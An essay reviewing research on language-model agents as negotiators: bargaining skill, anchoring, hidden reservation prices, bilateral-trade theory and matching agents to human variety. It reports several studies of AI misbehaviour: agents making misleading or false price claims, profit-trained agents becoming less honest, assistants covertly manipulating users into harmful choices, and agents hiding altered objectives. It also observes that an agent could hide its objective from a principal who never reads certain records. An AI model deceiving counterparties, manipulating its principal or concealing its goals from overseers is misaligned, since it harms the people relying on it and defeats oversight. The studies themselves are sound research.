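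More recent models also differ greatly in how well they bargain. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) tested six models available in late 2025. In one game, an item cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency and was worth 60 to the buyer. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, while GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, so a company that tested it only as a seller would have overestimated it as a purchasing agent. GPT-4.1 did much better than GPT-4.1 mini, although the two scored similarly on general benchmarks.

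Ríos and colleagues also looked for anchoring, the tendency of a first number to influence later judgements. They had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each negotiate against a copy of itself, with the seller's cost between 20 and 40 and the buyer's value between 60 and 80. They expressed every price as the fraction of the way from the cost to the value, so a price of 50 became 0.75 if the cost was 20 and the value 60. On this scale, the correlation between the seller's opening price and the final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini.

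The conversion could have produced some of that correlation. Even if a seller always opened at 50 and settled at 45, both numbers would rise and fall together on the converted scale as costs and values changed from game to game. A better test is to change only the opening price, as Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) did in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid an average of $444.60 for a camera when the seller opened at $550, and $432.10 when the seller opened at $520. When the buyer made the first offer, the average price fell to $422.60. Anchoring therefore seems real, at least in this older model.

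Sellers in Ríos and colleagues' experiment often opened at round numbers, especially 50, regardless of their cost. Every buyer valued the item at 60 or more, so a seller who opened at 50 gave up at least 10 units before the bargaining began. The seller didn't know the buyer's value, but an opening price that barely depends on cost is a poor way to find it out.

### What simple games could have predicted

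The fairness measured in ultimatum games seems to carry over to some negotiations. GPT-5.4 offered people 40% of the points, which is within the range people usually offer in the ultimatum game. The agents in the chip game and the *Risk*-like game were also more willing to agree than people were, much as many models are more cooperative than people in the prisoner's dilemma. However, these experiments didn't also measure the same agents' preferences in simple games, so the link is only suggestive.

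GPT-5.4 was accommodating in the Osaka experiment, but in the double auction that Struski and colleagues ran, it improved its offers by a cent at a time and left many profitable trades unmade. Its opening offers in Osaka would not have predicted these stalled auctions. The two experiments used different rules and instructions, and either could explain the difference in behaviour.

Ríos and colleagues ran the same models in more than one kind of game, including a multi-round ultimatum game. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned more than other proposers in that game too, and its advantage over GPT-4.1 mini was especially large. Bargaining strength carried over from this game to haggling more than fairness did. The standard dictator game couldn't have revealed that strength, because the other player has to accept whatever is offered.

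The standard games also can't test whether an agent respects a budget, because their rules make overspending impossible. In the dictator game, for example, the software would reject an attempt to give away $120 out of $100. The games leave out conversation too, so they can't test whether an agent would reveal its budget or haggle forever.

### Whether better prompts and models close the gaps

Better prompts can help agents negotiate, as the higher win rates in *Cooperate to Compete* show. Oh and colleagues also found that models bargained better when they received feedback on a score that combined price with how well the purchase matched what the buyer wanted. But in the chip game, having the models generate several proposals and choose among them made little difference, and in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers overspent despite being told not to.

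Software may be more reliable than instructions for enforcing strict limits. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, propose a program that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before the counterparty receives it. In their experiments, with 30 trials per condition, two models reached agreement about 97% and 93% of the time in free conversation and 100% when they had to follow a structured protocol. A similar check could block any payment above the principal's budget, but it couldn't detect whether an agent that settled for $80 could have got $88.

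The models also behaved differently under the same auction rules. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which every bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. One model did so in every trial and the other in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were close to that value. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most, so the auction results would not have revealed this difference.

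*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents in supply-chain negotiations with a theoretical benchmark of rational bargaining. More capable models captured more of the available surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that left them worse off than no deal. This suggests that selling below cost will become rarer as models improve.

The difference in willingness to agree may not disappear in the same way. In *Cooperate to Compete*, Gemini 3.1 Pro played much better than the average agent but differed more from people in how readily it accepted deals and promised troops. Newer models also aren't always better at unfamiliar tasks. Qian and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which are newer but smaller than the models in their main experiment, couldn't reliably propose valid trades.

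Better models cannot remove the disadvantage of having the weaker agent, since that depends on what the other side uses. If a shopper upgrades and gets a lower price, the seller loses what the shopper gains and has a reason to upgrade too. Zhu and colleagues are particularly concerned about consumers who rely on a small model on their own device while a large merchant uses a powerful one in the cloud. In their experiment, the seller's choice of model also affected the discount more than the buyer's did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points.

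## Whether an agent can keep its objective hidden from the other side

If economic games predict how an agent bargains, the other side can use those predictions too. A seller who knows that a buyer's agent will accept almost anything has no reason to offer it a good price. The same agent may do much better against a seller who can't tell it apart from a tougher agent.

### An ultimatum game with two kinds of responder

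Suppose a proposer has $100 to divide and wants to keep as much as possible. Half of all responders accept $1, as ChatGPT-4 usually did, and the other half reject anything below $40. A proposer who can tell them apart offers $1 to the first kind and $40 to the second. A proposer who can't has to make everyone the same offer:

- An offer of $1 succeeds half the time, so it earns 0.5 × $99 = $49.50 on average.
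- An offer of $40 always succeeds and earns $60.

The proposer therefore offers $40. A responder who would have accepted $1 gains $39 from secrecy, and the tough responder loses nothing. The proposer earns less than the $79.50 it would average if it could tell the two kinds apart.

This protection depends on how many responders would reject $1. If a share *q* of them accept it, the low offer earns 99*q* dollars on average, which is more than $60 once *q* exceeds 60/99, or about 61%.

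| Share who accept $1 | Average from offering $1 | Average from offering $40 | Best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $49.50 | $60 | $40 |
| 60% | $59.40 | $60 | $40 |
| 62% | $61.38 | $60 | $1 |
| 80% | $79.20 | $60 | $1 |

Beyond that point, the soft responders get $1, just as they would if the proposer knew their objective. The tough ones reject the $1 and get nothing, although the proposer would have offered them $40 if it had known they were tough. With 80% soft responders, a fifth of the games end with neither side getting any of the $100.

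The proposer doesn't need to be certain about a responder either. Suppose half of responders are soft and a test identifies each kind correctly 70% of the time. A responder who tests as soft is then 70% likely to be soft, so the proposer offers $1 instead of $40, which costs a soft responder $39. If less information leaked and the test were right only 60% of the time, the leak would do no harm, because $40 would still be the best offer to everyone.

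A soft agent is safe from exploitation only while enough other agents are tough that the other side can't assume it is soft. If most principals use the same soft model, the other side can guess what it is facing and push for more concessions. This is one reason to consider making agents as varied as people.

### When it helps to be known as tough

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to make concessions, as long as the other side knows. A responder who can't accept less than $40 gets $40 if the proposer knows this, but gets nothing if the proposer offers $1 on the assumption that it will be accepted.

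Hiring an agent is one way to make such a commitment. Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd showed in the 1980s that a firm's owner can earn more by giving the manager a goal other than profit, as long as rivals can see that goal. If firms compete by choosing how much to produce, a manager rewarded partly for sales will produce more, and rivals who expect this will cut back. If they compete on price, the owner does better with a manager who cares less about sales, because a manager known to keep prices high encourages rivals to do the same. The principal of an AI agent might likewise want to give it a visible objective that differs from the principal's own.

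Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, modelled how preferences evolve, depending on whether players can observe them. Players act on their own preferences, but a separate material payoff determines which preferences spread. If players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient. If they can't, it has to be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own action.

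A similar process could affect principals who choose agents for the $100 game. If proposers can see each agent's objective, a tough agent earns $40 and a soft one earns $1, so principals would switch to tough agents. If proposers can't see it, a soft agent receives the same offers as a tough one and never loses a deal, so it earns just as much while the offer is $40 and more if the offer falls to $1. No single principal then has a reason to choose a tough agent, even though the soft agents' good results depend on other principals having chosen tough ones.

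### Proof and silence

An agent can't convince the proposer that it will reject offers below $40 just by saying so, since an agent that would accept $1 can say the same. It needs proof. For example, the principal could install software that blocks any deal below $40 and have an independent auditor confirm this to the proposer.

If every tough agent provides such proof, the proposer can infer that an agent that provides none is soft, and will offer it $1.

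While fewer than 61% of responders are soft, tough agents have no reason to prove their minimum, because they already get $40 without proof. The proposer does have a reason to want proof, since telling the two kinds apart raises its average payoff from $60 to $79.50 when half of responders are soft. A large company that buys from thousands of agents could therefore announce that it will offer good terms only to agents with a certified minimum. Tough agents would lose nothing by complying, but soft agents could no longer get $40 by passing as tough.

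### What private prices cost both sides

In an ordinary sale, the seller wants to hide how low their cost is, and the buyer wants to hide how much they value the item. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this can prevent some deals that would benefit both sides, whatever the rules of the negotiation.

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies when each side knows only its own reservation price, the two prices are independent, and neither side can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. It also requires that either side can refuse to take part and that nobody subsidises them. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every trade in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

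A seller with a low cost will admit it only if doing so earns at least as much as claiming a higher cost, and a buyer with a high value will admit it only if doing so earns at least as much as claiming a lower one. Rewarding both sides for honesty in every worthwhile trade would take more money than the buyer pays, so a procedure that gets both sides to be honest has to give up some of those trades.

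Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. If every worthwhile trade took place, the average surplus would be $16.67 per pair, counting pairs that shouldn't trade as zero. To make all those trades happen, an outsider would have to subsidize each pair by at least the same amount.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least $25. It loses about 44% of the worthwhile deals, but these offer the smallest gains. Schottmüller (2023) notes in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* that the average surplus is $14.06, or 84.4% of the maximum.

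A simple procedure can achieve this result. Both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for $25 plus two thirds of the cost, and the buyer offers $8.33 plus two thirds of the value. A seller with a cost of $30 then asks for $45. A buyer who values the item at $60 offers $48.33, and they trade at $46.67. But a buyer who values it at $50 offers only $41.67, so they don't trade and lose a surplus of $20.

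The loss can be greater when costs and values are distributed differently. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best procedure always achieves at least half of the possible surplus, and in some cases barely more. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends the guarantee to a broad class of larger markets. Real negotiations can do worse, because the best procedure depends on knowing how costs and values are distributed.

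Average surplus can sometimes rise when the buyer and seller know less about their own value and cost. In one of Schottmüller's examples, converted to the same dollar scale, the buyer learns only whether the item is worth more than $33.33 to them, and the seller learns only whether the cost is below $66.67. They trade at $50 if both answers are yes. The average surplus rises to $14.81, although some trades lose money overall, such as when a buyer who values the item at $40 buys from a seller whose cost is $60.

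The buyer in the example doesn't know the item's exact value either, so the example doesn't show that a principal should tell an agent very little. A principal who knew that the item was worth $40 would tell the agent not to pay $50, and the advantage would disappear.

### How a counterparty can find out

If an agent runs on a commercial model, a counterparty who knows which one can pay for access and practise on a copy, which is impossible with a human negotiator. They can offer it $1 as many times as they like. They could also try out different arguments and use only the most successful one in the real negotiation.

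Such a test shows how the model behaves with the tester's instructions, which may differ from the principal's. In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, 253 prompts made the same model bargain in very different ways. But many principals probably write something close to "get me the best price", which is easy to guess. And in the $100 game, the test only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss to change the offer.

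A counterparty may be able to test the deployed agent itself. Suppose a shop's agent has a secret minimum price between $60 and $100, and customers can back out after it accepts an offer. A customer offers $80. If the agent accepts, the customer backs out and offers $70 in a new conversation, and if it refuses, the customer offers $90. Each conversation halves the range, so after five the customer knows the minimum to within $1.25. The shop could stop this by making acceptance binding, recognising returning customers or varying the minimum, though a varying minimum would sometimes make the agent refuse a profitable sale.

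An agent's ordinary moves can also reveal its objective. In the double auctions that Struski and colleagues ran, GPT-5.4 had a habit of answering an opening offer with its own reservation price, so anyone who had noticed the habit could have read the price from that answer. By contrast, in the experiment by Ríos and colleagues, the sellers that opened at 50 regardless of their cost revealed nothing about that cost through their opening offers.

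Finally, the agent may tell the other side its objective, much as some of the buyer agents that Zhu and colleagues tested revealed their budgets. Those models are old, and newer ones may reveal less.

A principal could keep its limit out of the agent's prompt and have separate software accept or reject each proposed deal. The agent couldn't reveal a limit it had never seen, but it would have more trouble planning its offers. A patient counterparty could still find the limit by trial and error.

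### Lies and silence in *Used Car Salesbots*

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested whether agents can profit from a secret. They had copies of the same model haggle over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice, for up to six rounds. In each round, both agents sent a message and named a price, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's.

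In some trials, only one of the agents knew both reservation prices. The other knew its own price and the range that its opponent's price came from. The informed agent got the worse deal with all five models, even though keeping its own limit secret and knowing the other side's should have given it a large advantage.

| Model | Informed seller's share of the surplus | Informed buyer's share of the surplus |
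|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.7% | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 41.7% | 34.5% |

When both agents knew both prices, they divided the surplus much more evenly, with the seller receiving between 43% and 50%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent set an ambitious starting price and the informed one moved towards it. The agents may also have favoured even splits. An agent that knows both limits can work out the midpoint and may start near it, while one that knows only its own limit can't do this and may ask for more. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

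Keeping a reservation price secret therefore helped these models much less than the $100 game would suggest. In that game, the proposer knows how to use what it learns about the responder, but an agent gains nothing from learning its opponent's limit if it then makes a generous offer.

Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, but this doesn't show that the agents overcame the problem Myerson and Satterthwaite identified, because the seller's highest possible limit was never above the buyer's lowest. For the rice, the seller would always accept $2.10 and the buyer would always pay it, so a deal was always worthwhile and both sides could know this.

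The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate the honesty of the messages from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. When one agent knew both prices, its average score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model and the role. The paper's abstract describes the agents as attempting to lie, but the results section reports that outright lies were rare. One exception was a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

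A buyer who hears "I'd rather not discuss my costs" knows that information is missing and can allow for that, but one who hears a false minimum may walk away from a good deal or pay too much. Under the honesty standards in Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline to share its costs but may not state a false minimum. Even so, the two Claude models had the lowest honesty scores when only one agent knew both prices. The differences were small, and the Claude models ran without extended reasoning while the other three models used theirs.

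An agent can keep its limit hidden only if it withholds it consistently. If it reveals the limit when that helps and refuses when it doesn't, the other side can infer from a refusal that the limit is generous. Strict honesty makes this inference harder to avoid, because a claim by an agent that never lies is as good as proof. Agents with tough limits could then prove them by stating them, and the other side would take silence as a sign of a softer limit. An honest agent can therefore keep its limit secret only if agents with tough limits also stay silent.

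### Training for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, by rewarding it for its share of the surplus. They trained it as a buyer against an unmodified seller, and as a seller against an unmodified buyer. In each case, the agent in training knew both prices.

Training the buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus, and training the seller raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. The trained agents had learned to use information that the original models failed to use. Their honesty scores fell by 0.35 points for the buyer and up to 0.72 points for the seller, although the reward included no term for deception.

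With one of the two methods, the trained seller's average price ended up above the buyer's reservation price, so the buyers lost money. Some of the seller's apparent skill therefore came from facing buyers that would exceed their own limit, when a better opponent would have walked away. A model trained in both roles kept its messages bland and friendly while its offers became extreme, which suggests that a counterparty should give more weight to the offers than to the tone.

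When the researchers trained one model to play both sides, the agents closed fewer deals, and their combined gains fell by up to 14% of the surplus in trials where only one side knew both prices. If every principal trains an agent for profit, the principals may earn less in total, much as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out that another language model could detect the dishonesty, but that model saw both agents' true prices. An auditor with access to the principal's instructions could also check an agent's claims against its true price, but a counterparty in a real negotiation couldn't.

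### Agents that missed a changed objective

*Used Car Salesbots* is about secret prices. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models notice when another agent's goal differs from the one they expect. They used Werewolf, a party game in which two secret werewolves try to eliminate the other players while the villagers try to identify the werewolves and vote them out. One villager, the Seer, can learn one player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect one player.

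The researchers changed the objective of one of the eight players so that it either cared only about its own survival or secretly worked for the opposing team. All the players in a game ran on the same model, either GPT-5 mini or one of three open models.

Changing the players' objectives changed what they did. As the Doctor, Qwen 3.5 27B protected itself 5.7% of the time normally and 38% of the time when its only objective was to survive. Villagers who worked for the werewolves made the village significantly less likely to win. The reasoning that players wrote before speaking also differed clearly with their objective, but their public statements looked much the same.

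Twice a day, Fauchard and colleagues asked each player whether anyone's true objective differed from the one expected of their role. They explained both kinds of changed objective in the question, but players whose own objectives were unaltered still said no in more than 90% of their answers.

A counterparty in a negotiation would have some advantages over these players. Votes and night-time actions are secret in Werewolf, so the players saw little except talk, whereas a negotiator sees every offer, and offers cost money. The players could also attribute any suspicious behaviour to someone being a werewolf, and each player saw only one game.

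A changed objective may be hard to spot in one conversation but much easier to spot in a large set of them. Across all the models, about 36% of the Seer's statements revealed its role when it had its normal objective, compared with about 20% when its only objective was to survive. Fauchard and colleagues caution that these figures are not exact, but a gap of that size could help a company with records of thousands of negotiations notice such a change.

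### Secrecy towards the principal

A principal usually wants its agent to hide the reservation price from the counterparty. Hiding an objective from the principal differs because the principal relies on the agent's advice and has less reason than the counterparty to check it.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people an AI assistant for either financial or emotional decisions. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. One group's assistant was neutral, a second group's was instructed to steer them covertly towards a harmful option, and a third group's had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

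In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option 42.3% of the time with the manipulative assistant and 12.8% of the time with the neutral one. For the financial scenarios, the paper's results section gives 61.4% and 28.3%, while its abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%. The effect is large either way. Adding the list of tactics barely changed how often people switched.

Most people didn't seem to notice the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those with the manipulative assistant found it helpful, compared with 97.5% of those with the neutral one. Only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, though the researchers hadn't asked about this directly. Among those whose assistant had the list of tactics, 28.9% mentioned such signs, so the tactics made the manipulation more obvious without making it more effective.

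The experiment suggests that principals can't rely on the conversation alone to notice a hidden objective. But the choices were hypothetical, and people might be more careful with their own money. The assistants were also explicitly told to manipulate people, so the experiment doesn't show that a model with a slight built-in bias would have a similar effect.

Ideally, an agent's objective would be clear to its principal and obscure to the counterparty. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, studied this problem in automated planning, without language models. In their example, factories A and B each have two packages, and a truck has to deliver two of the four. An ally and an opponent watch the truck, and each wants to know which of the six possible pairs it is delivering. The ally can tell which factory a package came from,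 but the opponent can't tell the packages apart.

If the truck takes one package from each factory, the ally can narrow the six possible pairs to four. If it takes both packages from factory A, the ally knows which pair the truck has. In either case, the opponent can't rule out any of the six. Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by subtracting the number of goals the ally still considers possible from the number the opponent does, then dividing by the total number of goals minus one. The first plan scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4, and the second scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, the maximum.

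This works only if the two observers see different things and the truck knows what each of them can see. The first condition normally holds for a principal and a counterparty, because the principal knows the instructions and can read the agent's private notes and reasoning, while the counterparty sees only messages and offers. In the Werewolf games, a changed objective was visible in the reasoning but hardly at all in the public statements, so a principal who read the reasoning would have had a much better chance of noticing the change than someone who saw only the statements. But an agent that knew which of its records the principal never read could hide its objective from the principal in the same way.

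## Whether agents' objectives can be matched to the spread of human objectives

Always splitting $100 evenly is an ordinary habit in one person, but it becomes a feature of the whole market when a model with that habit bargains for millions of people. Some researchers therefore try to make a model's outputs match the range of choices people make and how common each choice is. They call this distributional alignment. Variety can also protect an agent that concedes easily, because its counterparts may not be able to tell it from tougher ones.

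### One model with many clients

Suppose 100 investors each plan to sell their shares once the price has fallen by a certain percentage. Their limits run from 1% to 20%, with five investors at each whole number. A 4% fall makes 20 of them sell, and a 5% fall makes 25 sell. Now suppose they all use agents that run on one model with a limit of 5%, which would be normal for a single investor. Nobody sells after a 4% fall, but all 100 sell after a 5% fall, which makes the shared limit dangerous.

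*Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found similar sudden switches when language models chose between jobs. The study reused a field experiment in which applicants to a call centre chose between a standard office job and an alternative, such as working from home, at varying wages. As the wage gap changed, the share of people who chose each job changed gradually, but the eight language models tested, including GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, tended to switch abruptly. An employer who raised pay slightly might therefore attract a few more of the applicants who chose for themselves, but either none or nearly all of those who let one of these models choose.

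The model's abrupt switch is normal for an individual, since a single applicant would also switch at some particular wage. The switch matters because the same model may be choosing for everyone.

When agents act alike, clients with unusual preferences have the most to lose. Someone who would give up $5 an hour to work from home gets the same treatment as everyone else unless their instructions mention this preference. The market also loses the variety of strategies that lets traders discover better ones, and a counterparty who finds one agent's weakness can exploit it in all the others.

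Sameness also has advantages. A market operator who has tested the model knows roughly when every agent will switch, and two clients who give the same instructions can expect the same service.

### Matching the population or matching the principal

A developer who wants agents to reflect human variety could be trying to match the population, so that the agents as a group show the human distribution of objectives, or to match the principal, so that each agent has its own client's objective.

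Suppose 100 clients use the same model, and half want a tough bargainer while the other half want a soft one. If the model picks a style at random for each client, it produces about 50 tough agents and 50 soft ones, which matches the population. But only about half the clients in each group get the style they want. A model that was always soft would also suit half the clients, so the variety doesn't help them.

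Matching the spread of human objectives can hurt clients. If 80 of 100 clients want a tough bargainer, a model that is tough at random 80% of the time matches the population but is wrong for 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of clients, while a model that is always tough is wrong for only 20%.

If every agent's objectives match its principal's, the spread of objectives among agents will match the spread among principals. Principals' objectives could still be spread differently from those of the wider population, for example if tough bargainers were more likely to use agents.

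Someone selling a car through an agent needs the agent's objectives to match their own. A researcher simulating a population needs only the spread of objectives across agents to match the spread across people, and so does a market operator worried about everyone selling at once. Most research on distributional alignment is about simulation, so its success doesn't tell a client much about how well an agent would serve them.

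### Measuring the distance between two distributions

A common measure is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. Imagine each distribution as a pile of earth spread along a line. The distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves. If *U*(*x*) and *V*(*x*) are the shares of choices at or below *x* in the two distributions, the distance is the area between the two curves:

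∫ |*U*(*x*) − *V*(*x*)| d*x*

Suppose that, in a dictator game with $100, 30% of people give nothing, 20% give $20 and 50% give $50. Their average gift is $29. To match this spread, a model that always gives $50 would have to lower 30% of its gifts by $50 and 20% by $30, so its distance from people is 0.3 × $50 + 0.2 × $30 = $21. The table compares this model with two others and shows how often each would win the behavioural Turing test that Mei and colleagues used, by making a more common choice than a randomly drawn person does.

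| Model's choice | Average gift | Wins the Turing test | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $50 | $50 | 50% | $21 |
| Always $29 | $29 | 0% | $21 |
| $0 or $50, equally often | $25 | 35% | $4 |

The third model is by far the closest to the human distribution, although the first does best on the Turing test and the second has exactly the right average.

Saxena and colleagues found the same conflict in real models. They tested seven roles from Mei and colleagues' games, sorted the choices into ten bands, and compared language models with "decision models". Decision models are a newer type of AI that gives a probability for each option on a fixed list instead of writing an answer. Every language model won the Turing test more often than the four leading decision models did, but the decision models were significantly closer to the human distribution in 79 of 80 comparisons.

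The decision models' advantage is less impressive when compared with chance. The best of them was closer to people's choices than an even spread across the ten bands by only about 2.4% of the range, while GPT-6 Sol was further away than the even spread by about 16% of the range. A program that picked at random would have matched the spread of these players' choices better than GPT-6 Sol did, partly because choices in some games were spread quite evenly, but it would still be unsuitable to bargain for any of them.

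A small distance between the human and agent distributions in every game also doesn't show that the agents have human objectives. Suppose half of people are generous in two games and the other half are selfish in both. A model that chooses at random between being generous and being selfish in each game can match both distributions perfectly, but half of its agents will be generous in one game and selfish in the other, while none of the people are.

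### Personas drawn from real people

One way to produce variety is to give each copy of a model a different persona. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) describes models choosing between two ways of dividing money with another player. Models generally chose the larger total when their persona valued efficiency, the smaller gap when it disliked inequality, and more money for themselves when it was self-interested. The few exceptions included a DeepSeek model and Llama 3 70B, which didn't follow the persona that disliked inequality in a game where doing so would have been spiteful.

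To match a population, researchers also need to know how common each persona is. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) solves this by basing each persona on a real person. Each of its 1,000 agents was given one person's results on 21 measures of economic behaviour, along with that person's age, gender, country and score on a reasoning test, and then played the ultimatum game. Each persona therefore keeps that person's combination of traits.

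*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, family and politics. When told to answer as a typical human, Gemma 4 31B gave answers that resembled those of Catholic European countries. Telling it to answer as a typical person from another country moved its answers towards that country's, but not far enough.

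The researchers then turned real respondents' answers to some of the questions into short descriptions of their values. They gave these descriptions to 12 models and had the models answer other questions from the survey. For most combinations of model and country, the average answers were closer to the real national averages than when the prompts gave only a country or demographic details. The improvement was largest for countries that are probably rare in the training data, such as Ghana, which is encouraging for groups whose values models represent poorly by default.

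The answers still varied too little. Flattening the probabilities makes the answers more varied, but it also shifts the average towards the middle of the scale. Suppose a model gives the answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 4%, 32% and 64%, for an average of 2.6. Taking the square root of each probability and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 13%, 36% and 51%, and the average falls to 2.38. Abels and colleagues therefore added a correction that multiplies each probability by *e*^(*kr*), where *r* is the answer and *k* is the number that restores the original average. In this example, the corrected probabilities are about 6%, 28% and 66%, so the answers vary more than they did originally but still average 2.6.

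On questions that the researchers hadn't used to choose the amount of flattening, flattening brought the spread of answers much closer to people's. But it works by making each simulated person less certain of their answer. That is harmless in a survey simulation, where only the totals matter, but an agent that used the same method would sometimes act against its client's wishes to make the group's spread match people's. Abels and colleagues caution that accurate predictions for a population don't imply accurate ones for individuals. They tested only survey answers, so their results don't show that value personas would bargain as the real respondents do.

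### Fine-tuning on the whole distribution

Fine-tuning can give a model a single preference, such as a chosen level of risk aversion, but it can also teach the model how opinions vary across a group of people. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on questions from American opinion surveys. If 54% of people had chosen answer A, the training rewarded the model for giving A a probability of 54%.

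On questions it hadn't seen, the trained model's average Wasserstein distance from people's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. Flattening or sharpening all the original model's answer distributions by the same amount only reduced the distance to 0.17. The trained model's distance on its training questions was 0.12, so it had learned more than the answers to those questions.

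Jo also trained the model on one of eight topics at a time and tested it on the others. Training on any topic brought the model's answers closer to people's on nearly all the others. Some of the largest gains were on questions about trust in institutions after training on politics or the COVID-19 pandemic, so training seems to help most on related topics. Training on dictator games might likewise improve predictions for ultimatum games more than for used-car sales, but Jo used no economic games.

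Training the model on the distribution of opinions also lowered its scores on a general knowledge test. When Jo instead trained it on short answers from the quiz show *Family Feud*, its general knowledge scores improved, but about a third of its stories stopped too early and it told jokes without punchlines. Larger models may be less prone to these side effects, but a company that trains its agent to vary as people do should still retest its other abilities.

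Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on about 650,000 examples, drawn mostly from economic games and personality surveys, and tested them on people whose data they hadn't used in training. The models' predictions of how a population would answer improved by 46% to 63%, but their predictions for individuals, which an agent could use to match its client, improved by only 4% to 12%.

### Models before alignment training

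A base model is a language model trained to predict text written by people. Developers turn it into an aligned model by training it further to give answers that human raters approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether this further training makes models worse at predicting human behaviour.

The study compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models, each pair from the same developer, on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. At each decision, such as whether to accept an offer, each model received the game so far and assigned probabilities to the possible choices. The better model in a pair was the one whose probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did. The study left out pairs in which a model rarely gave a usable answer or both models predicted poorly.

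The table also includes two tests on games and gambles with only one decision.

| Decisions predicted | Base model better | Aligned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 75 | 4 |
| Buying from a seller who may be lying | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game | 81 | 13 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

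In the first four rows, base models won 213 comparisons and aligned models won 22. The typical gap in correlation ranged from 0.22 for the smallest models to 0.36 for the largest in bargaining, but was only 0.04 to 0.11 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and coordination game. Differences in prompt format don't explain the result, since base models still won about five times as often as aligned models when both received identical prompts.

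The aligned models' success in one-round games suggests that they hadn't become worse at everything. They also did better in the first round of bargaining, winning 61 comparisons to the base models' 32, but from the second round on the base models won 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people follow textbook predictions fairly closely in a single decision, but that later choices depend on what the other player has done. People may retaliate or bluff, and raters are unlikely to approve of a model that does so.

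This kind of training can narrow a model's range of choices by favouring answers with higher ratings. In theory, an optimally trained model multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by *e*^(*r*/*c*), where *r* is the answer's rating and *c* controls how far the model may move from the base version. Suppose a base model is equally likely to retaliate or stay polite after an insulting offer. If *r*/*c* is 3 higher for the polite answer, the odds of politeness become about 20 to 1, and the probability of retaliation falls from 50% to about 5%.

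Shapira and colleagues didn't measure which choices the raters had approved of, so their results fit this explanation but don't prove it. The models all had public weights. The people were playing against language models, usually without knowing it, and might have behaved differently towards a person sitting opposite them.

Companies couldn't get human-like variety simply by using base models as agents, because base models haven't learned to follow a principal's instructions and their output depends heavily on the form of the prompt. Removing a structured ending from the prompt that showed where the decision belonged reduced the probability that base models gave to valid decisions from about 90% to below 10%.

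### Predicting people and acting for them

A base model that gives retaliation a probability of 50% is forecasting what people will do. An agent can use this forecast to avoid provoking its counterparty, but its principal may not want the agent itself to retaliate half the time.

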